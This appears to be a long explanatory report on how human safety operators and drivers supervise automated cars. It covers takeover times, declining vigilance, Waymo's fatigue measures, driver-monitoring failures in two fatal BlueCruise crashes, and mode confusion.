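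*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in which 38 people had to take over for either a pedestrian who walked out and stopped in the road or a crashed vehicle blocking a lane. Beforehand, they did nothing, held a conversation or did a memory task. The type of hazard made the most difference. Takeovers for the pedestrian were longer and more variable, while the secondary tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car.

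The experiment is weak evidence that an operator can safely chat with a co-driver. Azimi and colleagues timed the manoeuvre from the first input until the driver had cleared the hazard, so their measure excludes the delay before the first input, when a distracted driver might lose time. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, too coarsely to reliably detect a delay of a few tenths of a second like the one in Körber's experiment. The finding about hazards is more useful to people who run test programmes, because handling stopped vehicles well does not show that an operator can handle a pedestrian whose next move is uncertain.

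### Two test-track results

On a test track, researchers can stage an emergency in a real car. In two Swedish studies with very different results, the car appeared to drive itself, but a test driver in the back seat controlled it with a second wheel and pedals that the participant could not see.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) asked people to supervise a highly reliable but imperfect system. The researchers told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders during the drive kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. After drivers had followed another car for 30 minutes, that car changed lanes and revealed a stationary dummy car or a garbage bag. The automation did not respond or give a warning. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the object.

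In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) went back to the recordings to time each driver's reactions. Pipkorn's thesis reports that drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed as often as those who did not, and started steering at about the same time. All but one of the drivers showed surprise, so they had almost certainly seen the object, which was either a bag or a dummy car. Some of those who crashed reached for the wheel too late, and some never reached for it. The dummy car, being larger, surprised drivers earlier than the bag did, but they did not steer any earlier, so something other than noticing the object was delaying them.

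The researchers think the drivers crashed because they expected the car to avoid the object. In interviews afterwards, drivers who had crashed said they had expected this, while those who had avoided the object had been unsure or had not expected the car to act. Ljung Aust (2020), in *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a Volvo Cars presentation, compares how the two groups rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7, and according to Pipkorn only drivers with high trust crashed. The interviews are imperfect evidence, because drivers who crashed may have been making excuses. But the recordings fit their account, since drivers who were visibly surprised and still did nothing behaved as if they were waiting for the car to act.

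*Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of 17 Volvo employees who did not work on automation. They played a game on a tablet while the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. A tone, a tug of the seat belt and a message on the display then signalled them to take over. Five to seven seconds later, the vehicle in front pulled away and revealed a lane of cones laid out like road works. All 17 drivers resumed control well before the cones, and nobody crashed.

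| | Victor and colleagues | Pipkorn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's job before the event | Watch the road throughout | None, free to play a game |
| Warning | None | Tone, seat-belt tug and message |
| When it came | Not applicable | 9 to 11 s before the first cone |
| Experience of the event | New to the driver | Driven twice by hand beforehand |
| Crashes | 21 of 76 drivers | 0 of 17 drivers |

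The takeovers went less smoothly than the final row suggests. Drivers had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds to switch off the automation, and after the 14-minute automated drive, four let go too soon and had to try again. Three were still not ready when the cones appeared. Drivers took an average of 3.5 seconds to switch it off after the 14-minute drive and 2.9 seconds after the 4.5-minute drive. Pipkorn and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the buttons rather than fatigue, because it shrank to about 0.2 seconds when they excluded the drivers who had let go too soon. An operator who practises with the controls should not have this problem.

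After taking over, the drivers began steering around the cones slightly earlier than when they had driven manually the whole time. They drove a little faster and cornered a little harder, but never came close to an emergency swerve.

None of the 17 people crashed, but with so small a group, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 16%. Even so, luck can hardly explain the gap between the studies. If the true rate had been 28%, the chance of all 17 people avoiding a crash would be about 1 in 240.

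The two studies differ in several ways, and the cones were designed to be easier than an object in the lane. Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), describes further work that addresses this difference in difficulty. When an automated car issued a takeover request before the same conflict in which some supervising drivers had crashed, the crash rate fell to zero, so the difficulty of the event can't be the main explanation.

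A takeover request attracts drivers' attention and also tells them that they have to act. Victor's drivers were already looking at the object but did not know they had to deal with it. In one sense, the people playing a game had an easier job than the people watching the road, because the car told them when to take over.

Timing matters because people need a few seconds to get ready. In many simulator experiments, the request comes just as the hazard appears. A driver who has been using automation then has to find the wheel and pedals, while the manual driver in the comparison group is already using them. Pipkorn points out that this head start may explain some of the poor driving that researchers have attributed to automation. In the cone study, the drivers could get ready before there was anything to avoid. But an early request doesn't guarantee attention. In doctoral research, Pipkorn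 found that drivers looked at the road less than manual drivers do for up to 15 seconds after a request, although most people can switch off the automation much sooner.

The drivers in the cone study had driven through the same cones twice before the first automated drive, so they knew what was coming. Nobody has separated the benefit of expecting the cones from the benefit of the warning.

### From simulators to paid operators

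Operators would probably do better than the participants in these experiments. Simulators appear to exaggerate delays. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a comparison by Eriksson and colleagues in which takeovers took 1.4 seconds longer on average in a simulator than on the road. Simulators are more reliable for comparing two conditions than for measuring how long takeovers actually take, partly because nobody can get hurt in one. Experimenters also usually give participants something else to do, whereas an operator should already be watching the road with hands near the wheel. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for takeovers in real cars, using records from four manufacturers.

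Other differences, though, suggest that safety drivers may do worse than simulator participants. In Liang and colleagues' simulator experiment, the takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds into each session, and every participant knew there would be one. An operator may go hours without an emergency, and attention declines much sooner than that. Training may partly make up for this, but simulator experiments with ordinary drivers can't measure how much.

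The largest gap is between responding to a takeover request and responding to a failure that comes without warning. A takeover time measured from a chime doesn't include the time a driver needs to notice the problem or decide whether the car has already dealt with it. Adding a second or so to the simulator average would not correct for this, because the delay depends on how the car normally behaves.

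Go back to the stopped car 150 metres ahead, and suppose the automation usually brakes for such things at 4 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second it would start braking 3.75 seconds before impact, which is 1.25 seconds after the stopped car comes into view. An operator who waits to see whether the car brakes has 1.6 seconds left, out of the original 2.9, to realise that it hasn't and to brake hard. In general the time left is

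(v/2) × (1/c − 1/a)

where v is the speed, c the car's normal braking and a the hardest braking available. The distance at which the hazard came into view does not appear in the formula. On a straight road with the stopped car visible from 300 metres, an operator who waits for the usual braking point still has only 1.6 seconds. If engineers let the software brake later and harder, at 5 metres per second squared, that falls to 0.9 seconds, even though the sensors and the operator are as good as before.

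Victor's drivers made roughly this mistake. A paid operator has some protection against it, because the operator knows that the software is unfinished and the employer can set a rule for when to stop waiting. But the experimenters had also told Victor's drivers about the system's limits, and that warning apparently had less influence than the 30 minutes of good driving that followed. An operator may have seen the system drive well for months.

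A rule that tells operators to brake before the car normally would restores most of the time budget. But operators will then often brake when the software was about to do so itself, which annoys engineers because they can't see what it would have done, and occasionally endangers the driver behind. A company that criticises its operators for unnecessary interventions is in effect asking them to wait, when at 67 mph they have only about a second and a half to spare.

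## How attention falls while watching an automated car

The second or two that a safety operator has to take over is useful only if they are paying attention when the hazard appears. Psychologists call watching for rare events a vigilance task, and the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited came from laboratory studies of such tasks.

### Why rare events are hard to catch

People are more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare, even before they have had time to get tired. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, viewers could spot most of them in less than half a second of footage, but when only 1% did, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Safety operators deal with far rarer events. If the software fails once every 50,000 miles and an operator covers 100 miles a shift, the operator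 will face a failure about once in 500 shifts, or roughly every two years.

Detection gets worse the longer a driver watches, and researchers disagree about why. On the underload account, the driver has too little to do and becomes underaroused. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, a study of brain activity in partly automated driving, describes this idea. On the overload account, the driver has to keep checking things that nearly always turn out to be harmless, which drains attention faster than it recovers.

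The two accounts lead to opposite predictions. If drivers are underloaded, a busier road or a small extra task should help them, and they should describe the job as easy but dull. If they are overloaded, the same changes should make them perform worse, they should call the job demanding, and rest should be the remedy. An employer therefore needs to know which account is right before giving drivers something else to do. Both may be right in different conditions, and *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists both understimulating tasks and sustained high workload among the causes of fatigue that researchers have studied.

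### Forty minutes in a simulator

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people watch the road for hazards during a 40-minute ride in a simulated automated car. Drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. The drivers also rated the work as demanding and stressful and found it hard to stay engaged.

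A follow-up study, Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), tested the overload account more directly. The researchers told 60 licensed drivers that they would not need the steering wheel or pedals. The drivers had to look at vehicles stopped at intersections and identify those that stuck out into the drivers' own lane. The automated car could not detect these vehicles. The researchers varied how often there was something to check (the event rate) and how hard it was to know where to look (the spatial uncertainty).

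The drivers did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. If they had been underloaded, more events should have kept them alert. Accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the 40 minutes, and even in the first ten minutes drivers caught at best about 88% of the hazards. Greenlee told the radio station KTTZ that the task's high attentional demands were causing the decline.

Poor detection in the harder conditions is only weak evidence that overload causes the decline, because a harder task produces more mistakes from the first minute, whatever causes the later decline. Greenlee also told KTTZ that the size of the decline depended on how difficult and complex the task was, which is stronger evidence. But neither experiment reproduced a long, empty highway at night. The drivers had a supply of stopped cars to judge, as an operator in a busy city would. Attention may well fade from overload in the city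 and from underload on the highway.

A modest fall in detection can mean a large rise in missed hazards. Suppose a driver detects 88 of every 100 hazards at the start and 7% fewer later. The driver then misses about 18 in 100 instead of 12, which is about 50% more. If detection falls by 21%, the driver misses about 30 in 100. Paid operators may detect more hazards at the start, but they also watch for longer. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's baseline of one break every two hours lets them watch for three times as long as these drivers did.

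### Evidence from real cars

People driving by hand also get slower at detecting things over time, so automation cannot explain all of the decline in the simulator. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, compared manual and partly automated driving on real roads, using four cars that included a Tesla Model 3 and a Cadillac. Drivers' performance on a detection task fell more over time with the automation on than with it off.

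This supports the simulator findings, although responding to an experimenter's signal differs from spotting a car about to pull out. The task can also change what it measures, because it gives a bored driver something to do. *Underload on the Road*, a review of how researchers measure vigilance in partly automated cars, notes that such tasks can be cumbersome for drivers but show gradual changes better than tests given after the drive. It also reports that drivers typically respond more slowly to automation failures the longer they have been driving.

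Private drivers have the further problem that they stop trying to watch, as some of Google's employees did in the company's 2012 and 2013 trial. The NTSB cites studies in which ordinary drivers handled phones and in-car screens more, and looked away from the road for longer at a time, when partial automation was on. The amount of distraction differs between makes of system, so automation alone doesn't determine it.

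### Waymo's fatigue programme

Waymo tries to catch fading attention among its autonomous specialists in several ways at once. Favaro and colleagues describe twenty measures in its programme, grouped under five headings. Many are recommendations to the contractors who employ the specialists.

Under the first heading, education, specialists learn what causes fatigue, how to recognise it and what to do about it. Anyone who has frequent or severe episodes should be reassessed before working alone.

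The second is reporting, through a short survey that specialists fill in when they start or resume watching the automation. They rate how sleepy they have felt over the past five minutes on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who score 6 or more are advised to take an extra break and then repeat the survey. Employers are not supposed to use the scores to judge performance, since that would reward people for claiming to be alert. Even honest answers can miss a loss of vigilance, because vigilance can fall well before a person feels sleepy.

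Real-time vigilance assessment, the third heading, can detect fatigue that the specialist hasn't noticed. A camera system tracks eye closure, eye movement and head movement, and if it detects fatigue it can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light. It also sends the video to several remote raters, who independently score the specialist's drowsiness on a five-level scale. Slower blinks and longer glances suggest slight drowsiness, while eye closures of more than four seconds suggest falling asleep. Raters also check specialists routinely, and they don't know which videos the system has flagged, so its results can't influence their ratings. If the rating is high, a supervisor calls the specialist and may suggest a break or, in serious cases, have someone collect both the specialist and the car.

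The choice between underload and overload matters most for the fourth heading, supplemental engagement. When a specialist has had little to do for a while, the car may ask a question aloud about the driving conditions, and the specialist answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. A missed answer can trigger a second question, and a second miss can lead to a call, an alert or an instruction to pull over. The reasoning is that people perform best with a moderate amount of stimulation. If Greenlee's explanation is right, though, extra questions in heavy traffic would do harm. Waymo allows for this by having the car ask questions only when interaction has become infrequent and by letting specialists ignore any question. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in alertness is short-lived, so the questions must be repeated.

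A second alert deals with accidental takeovers. If a specialist knocks the accelerator when the car hits a pothole, the automation may switch off, and a tired specialist may miss the first warning. The car can then warn them again if they do not start driving.

The last heading is scheduling. When shifts have to move, they should move later rather than earlier, because this disrupts sleep less. Specialists can take extra breaks when they want, and supervisors can offer a break to someone who has not noticed their fatigue. Tired specialists can also switch to work off the road, which makes it easier for them to admit they are tired.

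Waymo built all this partly because having a second person in the car had not been enough. Specialists had trouble noticing and reporting a colleague's fatigue, and they tended to assume that all was well until the other person spoke up. They also timed their extra breaks to suit their colleague rather than themselves.

The programme is plausible, but Favaro and colleagues give no figures on whether it reduces missed hazards. They write that most of the research behind its measures concerns tasks other than supervising advanced automation, and that several measures need more validation. Waymo could count the drowsy specialists its cameras detect, but that would not show how many hazards the other specialists miss. The brain-activity study of audiovisual messages has a similar limitation, since better processing of traffic information is encouraging but does not show that people miss fewer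 hazards.

### How a car decides that someone is watching

Private drivers have no supervisor on the phone, so the car has to check whether they are watching the road. In Ford's BlueCruise, a camera on top of the steering column estimates where the driver is looking from eye and head position. The software assigns each glance to a zone, such as the windshield, instrument panel, central screen or footwell, and counts only glances at the windshield as watching the road.

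When the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car shows a message and sounds a chime. For a driver who is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds after the message. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

This design assumes that a driver who glances at the road sees what is there, and that a driver whose eyes point at the windshield is looking through it at the road. In the two fatal crashes that the NTSB investigated, the first assumption failed in San Antonio and the second in Philadelphia.

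### San Antonio: glances that reset the timer

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 when it hit a Honda standing in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Mustang's driver nor the car itself braked or steered. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at that speed. Subtracting 2.4 seconds for hard braking leaves about 9.5 seconds to start braking, far more than most people in takeover experiments need.

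The driver had been following directions to a charging station on the central screen. He received alerts for looking away, at 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road after each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

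The driver-monitoring system's five-second timer reset whenever the driver looked at the windshield for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and keep repeating this, watching the road 4% of the time without an alert. Each of the San Antonio driver's last looks at the screen was also shorter than the two seconds that US guidelines for in-car devices allow, but together they left him no time to work out that the Honda wasn't moving.

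Even one look away from the road can slow a driver's response to a hazard. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and did not crash. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often. These drivers were driving manually, so they at least knew that they had to brake.

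The driver in the San Antonio crash had set off only about half an hour earlier, and investigators found no sign of fatigue. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and the NTSB attributed his distraction to overreliance on the automation. According to Ford's notes of a conversation two weeks after the crash, he said he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

The Honda driver's blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the Texas legal limit of 0.08. Alcohol may be why the Honda had stopped, but investigators could not establish the reason.

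### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Hyundai's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota to help. The crash killed the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota, one while standing outside and the other while getting out of his car.

The monitoring system recorded the Ford driver as looking at the windshield throughout the five seconds before impact and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a photograph the system took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in the same model of car and asked him to look at a phone held there, first upright and then sideways. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time. Its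 camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it can't see an object between the wheel and the windshield.

Hands-free mode had been on for less than a minute and a half, so time on watch explains even less here than in San Antonio. Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but they would not show app use.

She had also been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of the blood, which is equivalent to about 0.105 in whole blood. The body removes between 0.01 and 0.025 an hour, so the NTSB estimated her level at the time of the crash as 0.14 to 0.19, roughly twice the legal limit. A second test found traces of cannabis, which may have impaired her further, but nobody recorded when that sample was taken.

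Ford did not design the camera system to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. The car has a separate drowsiness feature, but it relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it can't work while BlueCruise is steering, which is when a drowsy driver is most likely to go unnoticed.

Speed made all of this worse, as the car approached at about 71 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Hyundai could have been visible from 524 feet. The time budget from that distance, again assuming braking at 7 metres per second squared, depends heavily on speed.

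| Speed | Time until impact | Time budget |
|---|---|---|
| 71 mph | 5.0 s | 2.8 s |
| 65 mph | 5.5 s | 3.4 s |
| 45 mph | 7.9 s | 6.5 s |

These are upper limits, because a car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the Hyundai and may have blocked the view until then. The middle row is included because Ford offered a cruise control that reads speed limits, but did not require it with BlueCruise. Ford also let drivers set it up to 20 mph over the limit, so it could have allowed 65 mph even if the driver had switched it on. The NTSB found that both her speeding and Ford's failure to tie the two systems together properly contributed to the crash. It did not try to divide the blame between alcohol, the phone and speed, which is probably impossible.

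### What Euro NCAP and the IIHS test

Other organisations already ask for more than Ford's system provided. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, requires camera-based monitoring for its top ratings and sets limits on how long a driver may look away. The NTSB compared the system in the two Fords with these limits.

| | The two Fords | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
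| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they total 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the clock | 0.2 s | 2 s, for repeated looks |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The rule on repeated looks might not have saved the San Antonio driver, though it seems to fit his case. If he never looked at the road for two full seconds between the two alerts, his time looking away would have reached 10 seconds by the second alert at the latest, 8 seconds before the crash. If he looked up for two seconds after the second alert, the count would have started again, and the 4 seconds he looked away in the last 5 would have been too few to trigger another warning. The car did not record where he was looking in between, so nobody knows which happened.

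In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has published a test protocol for partly automated cars. Its testers check how accurately the system tracks the driver's eyes and head, and whether it detects a driver holding a rectangular object that stands in for a phone. They also try to fool it, for example by hanging a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand.

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard, and the NTSB has asked the federal road safety regulator to require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and can distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. All these tests and rules cover cars sold to the public, so a robotaxi developer has to find out for itself whether its cameras work on its operators.

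### Looking without understanding

Better cameras can detect much of the inattention involved in these crashes. Closed eyes, a drooping head and a gaze turned to a screen are all visible, as were the Uber operator's downward glances in Tempe. A better-placed camera could also show a phone.

A gaze monitor could not have identified the drivers in the Swedish test-track study who crashed while looking straight at the object. Those drivers would have passed every gaze test in the table above, as would an operator who is daydreaming with their eyes on the road. Shortening the timer from five seconds to three would not change this.

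Waymo's spoken questions reveal slightly more than a camera does, because a correct answer shows that the specialist is awake and has noticed something about the road. But a person can correctly report that it is raining and still not realise that the car isn't slowing down. Any comments specialists make on the car's driving are probably more revealing. An operator who says the car should be braking by now has made the judgement that a takeover depends on. Asking for constant commentary would add to the workload, though, and operators can only make such comments if they know what the car is supposed to be doing.

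## When people misread what the automation is doing

Operators misread automation in two main ways, and researchers often call both mode confusion. An operator may be mistaken about the mode, thinking the automation is on when it has switched off, or that it is handling both steering and speed when it is handling only speed. An operator may also have a faulty mental model, knowing which functions are on but expecting them to deal with a hazard they can't handle. A glance at a good display can correct a mistake about the mode, but a driver with a faulty mental model can read the display correctly and still expect too much of the automation.

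### How each mistake spoils a takeover

When the automation is off and the operator thinks it is on, nobody is driving. No rare software failure has to happen first, because the next bend or slow car is enough. The same goes for steering when only the speed control is working. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) enters a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres while its wheels point straight ahead. After t seconds it has drifted across the lane by about

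v²t²/(2R)

where v is the speed and R the radius of the bend. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side and uses it up in 1.4 seconds. Most drivers would notice this, but someone with their hands in their lap has very little time to correct it.

An operator approaching a stopped car waits for automatic braking that doesn't happen. In the earlier example at 67 mph, this wait left only 1.6 seconds to act. The operator loses about the same amount of time whether the speed control is off or is on but unable to recognise the obstacle.

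Mode confusion can also make people do the wrong thing. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as an action that would suit one mode of a device when the device is in another. The error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine on which the same input does different things in different modes. In a Volvo that researchers tested in Gothenburg, for instance, one steering-wheel button switched partial automation both on and off. A driver who pressed the button to take control, not realising that the automation had already switched off, would have turned the automation back on. Novakazi et al. (2025) also describe the opposite mistake, in which drivers thought a level of automation was off when it was active. Such a driver may steer against the car.

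Drivers' misunderstandings can be much more basic than a misjudgement about stopped cars. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* reports that 6% of surveyed drivers thought it would be acceptable to nap while using Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation system, and 3% thought the same of other makers' systems.

### Airline pilots and their modes

The classic account of mode confusion comes from aviation. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), drew on studies of pilots in "glass cockpits", where computer screens had replaced most of the dials. These aircraft had many ways of doing the same job, such as several modes for a descent. The pilot had to know how each mode behaved, pick the right one and keep track of which was active. Sarter and Woods argued that designers create new kinds of error when they add modes without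 helping people with this extra work.

Designers of ordinary computer programs already knew about mode errors, but a word processor usually stays in the mode its user chose. An aircraft's automation can change mode without a command, when it reaches a target altitude or a protection limit takes effect. The pilot may learn of the change only from a few letters on a screen.

A simulator experiment from the same line of research put 20 airline pilots through situations that rarely arise in normal flying. In one, they had to abort a takeoff while the automatic throttle was set to takeoff thrust. Thirteen did not understand how the throttle worked during the takeoff run, three understood it but couldn't apply what they knew, and only four responded correctly. Later the aircraft lost the radio signal that guides its descent to the runway, and the matching symbols vanished from the display. Some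 pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking straight at the place where the symbols had been. People are bad at noticing that something has disappeared, so drivers may not notice that steering assistance has dropped out if the car signals it only by removing an icon.

### Studies on real roads

In *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (2020), Wilson and colleagues studied 21 drivers using a partly automated car on a public highway in normal traffic. Drivers often switched the automation off by accident because they had trouble with the physical controls, and some still believed it was driving. They missed the sound the car made when the automation switched off, and they tended to notice mode changes from the car's speed rather than from the display. For example, some noticed when the car failed to slow down as they expected, by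 which point they had already lost part of the time available for braking.

Banks and colleagues (2018), in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, analysed video of people using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S on the open road. Some drivers failed to engage it properly, and some misread whether it was on even though the display showed them. Endsley, a specialist in how people keep track of complex systems, recorded her own experience of a Model S over six months (2017, cited in Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025, *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding*). Her problems included mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes. One driver's diary can't show how common mode confusion is, but it suggests that expertise doesn't prevent it.

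The most detailed recent study involved three modes. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, had 16 drivers take a modified Volvo XC90 along a city highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. They could drive manually, use Level 2 whenever they liked, or use Level 3 on stretches where the car offered it. A hidden driver in the back seat did the Level 3 driving. The researchers had explained both systems beforehand, in about the detail a buyer might get from a dealer, and they counted these errors and oddities:

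| What the drivers did | Times observed | Explanation other than mode confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | A slip of the foot |
| Tried to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | Trial and error |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | Testing the car, or misunderstanding the instructions |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | Habit or caution |
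| Were unsure of the mode after Level 3 ended | 3 | None, since they said they were confused |

Kim and colleagues use "mode confusion" broadly enough to cover most of these cases. A stricter count would include the three drivers who lost track of the mode after Level 3 ended, at least some of the accidental switch-offs, and an unknown share of the 11 hands-off cases. In nine of those 11, the drivers let go completely. They may have thought they were in Level 3 or trusted Level 2 too much, and the camera footage doesn't show which.

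The three drivers who were unsure of the mode had understood the takeover request, but not what came after it. Two of them had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected the car to return to it, but it went to manual driving. This is the more dangerous way to be wrong, because the driver expects help with steering and gets none. All three cases came at the first takeover request of the drive, so people seem to learn this quickly. They were slower to learn from accidental switch-offs. Drivers who pressed the accelerator for too long saw that Level 2 had gone off but didn't know why, and did it again.

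These studies show that mode confusion occurs in real traffic, with working displays, within minutes of an explanation. None of them gives a rate that would apply to everyday driving, because the samples are small and most of the drivers were new to the car.

### BlueCruise's two modes

Ford's BlueCruise shows how a driver could get confused without any fault in the system. The NTSB describes these differences between its two modes in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E:

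| | Hands-required mode | Hands-free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Any road with suitable lanes and markings | Mapped highways that Ford calls "Blue Zones" |
| Maximum cruise speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |
| Hands on the wheel | Throughout | Only to switch it on |
| How the car checks on the driver | Camera and steering-wheel sensor | Camera |
| Subscription | Not needed | Needed |

The automatic switch to hands-required mode above 80 mph is easy to miss. A driver who speeds up to pass a truck has not asked for a new mode, and the car still steers just as it did before. The only clue is the icon on the instrument panel, and the driver has good reason to be looking at the road instead. This situation has all the elements of the cockpit problem: several modes, a small signal, and a change that the person did not command.

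If the driver misses the icon, the steering-wheel sensor is the backup. The car shows a warning after 15 seconds without any force on the wheel, during which it travels a third of a mile at 80 mph. The warning may come sooner in practice. A log of about ten minutes from earlier in the trip that ended in the San Antonio crash contains two warnings to hold the wheel. Both appeared as the car changed from hands-free to hands-required mode, probably because the driver's hands had already been off the wheel for some time, and he responded within two seconds each time. The warnings therefore worked, at least for a driver willing to follow them.

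Both cars in the BlueCruise crashes were in hands-free mode, so the drivers were allowed to take their hands off the wheel. The NTSB does not list mode confusion as a cause of either crash.

Mistaking one BlueCruise mode for the other is also a fairly mild error, since the car performs the same driving tasks in both. Other settings do change what the car does. Without affecting BlueCruise, the driver can turn off automatic emergency braking and choose whether cruise control follows the posted speed limit. The two modes and two optional functions make eight combinations, not counting manual driving or cruise control alone. A driver who wrongly thinks emergency braking is on is relying on protection they don't have. The car turns emergency braking back on at the next start, which limits how long this mistake can last.

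The cruise control's most important limit is that it doesn't slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, and no setting covers this. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but it doesn't specifically mention this limit. A driver could have known which mode was on, read the manual and still expected a car traveling at 70 mph to brake for a stopped vehicle.

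### Whether paid operators do better

Nobody appears to have published a direct study of mode confusion among safety operators, so any conclusions about them have to come from comparing their work with that of people researchers have studied.

Operators have some clear advantages over private owners, many of whom don't know what their car can do. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of recent cars that came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these, 17.1% wrongly believed that their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% that it had no lane keeping. An employer can teach drivers what features a car has in a morning. A car under test for Level 4 may also have fewer modes than a family car, since its software usually does the whole driving task or none of it. This leaves drivers little chance to think the car is steering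 when it is only controlling speed.

Operators can still misread whether the automation is on or off, and they may switch between the two many times in a shift. Waymo has an extra alert for specialists who accidentally turn the automation off by bumping the accelerator, which suggests that the company considers this confusion a real risk for trained people.

The pilots are probably the best guide to how professional experience affects these errors. Fourteen of the 20 in the simulator experiment had flown glass-cockpit aircraft for an airline, and six were still converting to them. Five of those six forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience clearly helped with this routine step but helped much less in unusual situations, and the two groups differed markedly on only three of the tasks. Some experienced pilots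 were surprised afterwards by gaps in their knowledge that normal flying had never exposed. Safety operators will likely also seldom forget to check whether the automation is on, but they may still misjudge what it will do in the new situations they are employed to handle.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct way to prevent this confusion is to remove modes. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers who alternated between Levels 2 and 3 lost track of the mode more and made more errors than drivers who had only Level 2. Mohammad and colleagues think strict limits on the number of modes are impractical across the industry, because regulations and manufacturers' designs vary so much. But a company running its own test fleet can turn off the carmaker's original driver assistance and make the car always return to manual driving after a takeover,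 so that operators don't have to remember what was on before.

Clearer displays help with some mistakes but not others. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues showed each of 1,080 people with Level 2 experience one of 45 instrument displays and asked what the driver had to do. When the display showed nothing about hands, only 82.5% correctly said that the driver must keep them on the wheel, even though the survey's introduction had told everyone to do so. An icon of hands on a wheel raised this to 87.8%, and adding a line of text to the icon raised it to 94.4%. How the display drew the lane and the car in front made no significant difference to whether people understood who was controlling steering and speed. Plain words worked better than pictures, at least for people studying a still image at a desk, but drivers at highway speed look at the panel much less.

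The driver can also feel the mode through the steering wheel. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports a simulator study in which 24 drivers overtook on a two-lane road and had to step in when the automation failed without warning. In one version, the driver and the car steered together, each feeling the other's force on the wheel. In the other, they traded control. Drivers who resisted the wheel more tended to feel that the car understood them less. The paper recommends using touch, sight or sound to make it easy to intervene and clear who has authority. This is sensible advice, but a correlation with drivers' feelings about the car is only indirect evidence that they would know which mode it was in.

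Spoken confirmation takes little effort, but researchers have hardly tested it. Pilots say aloud who has control when they hand over an aircraft, and a safety operator could do the same with a co-driver by calling "manual" or "auto" at every change. The call is useful only if somebody checks it. An operator might say "auto" out of habit after failing to engage the system, and the co-driver would have to look at the display to catch the mistake. With a single operator, the car could speak instead, although drivers in Wilson's study missed a sound that accompanied a change of mode. A spoken word might work better than a chime because it carries more information, but researchers would have to test that.

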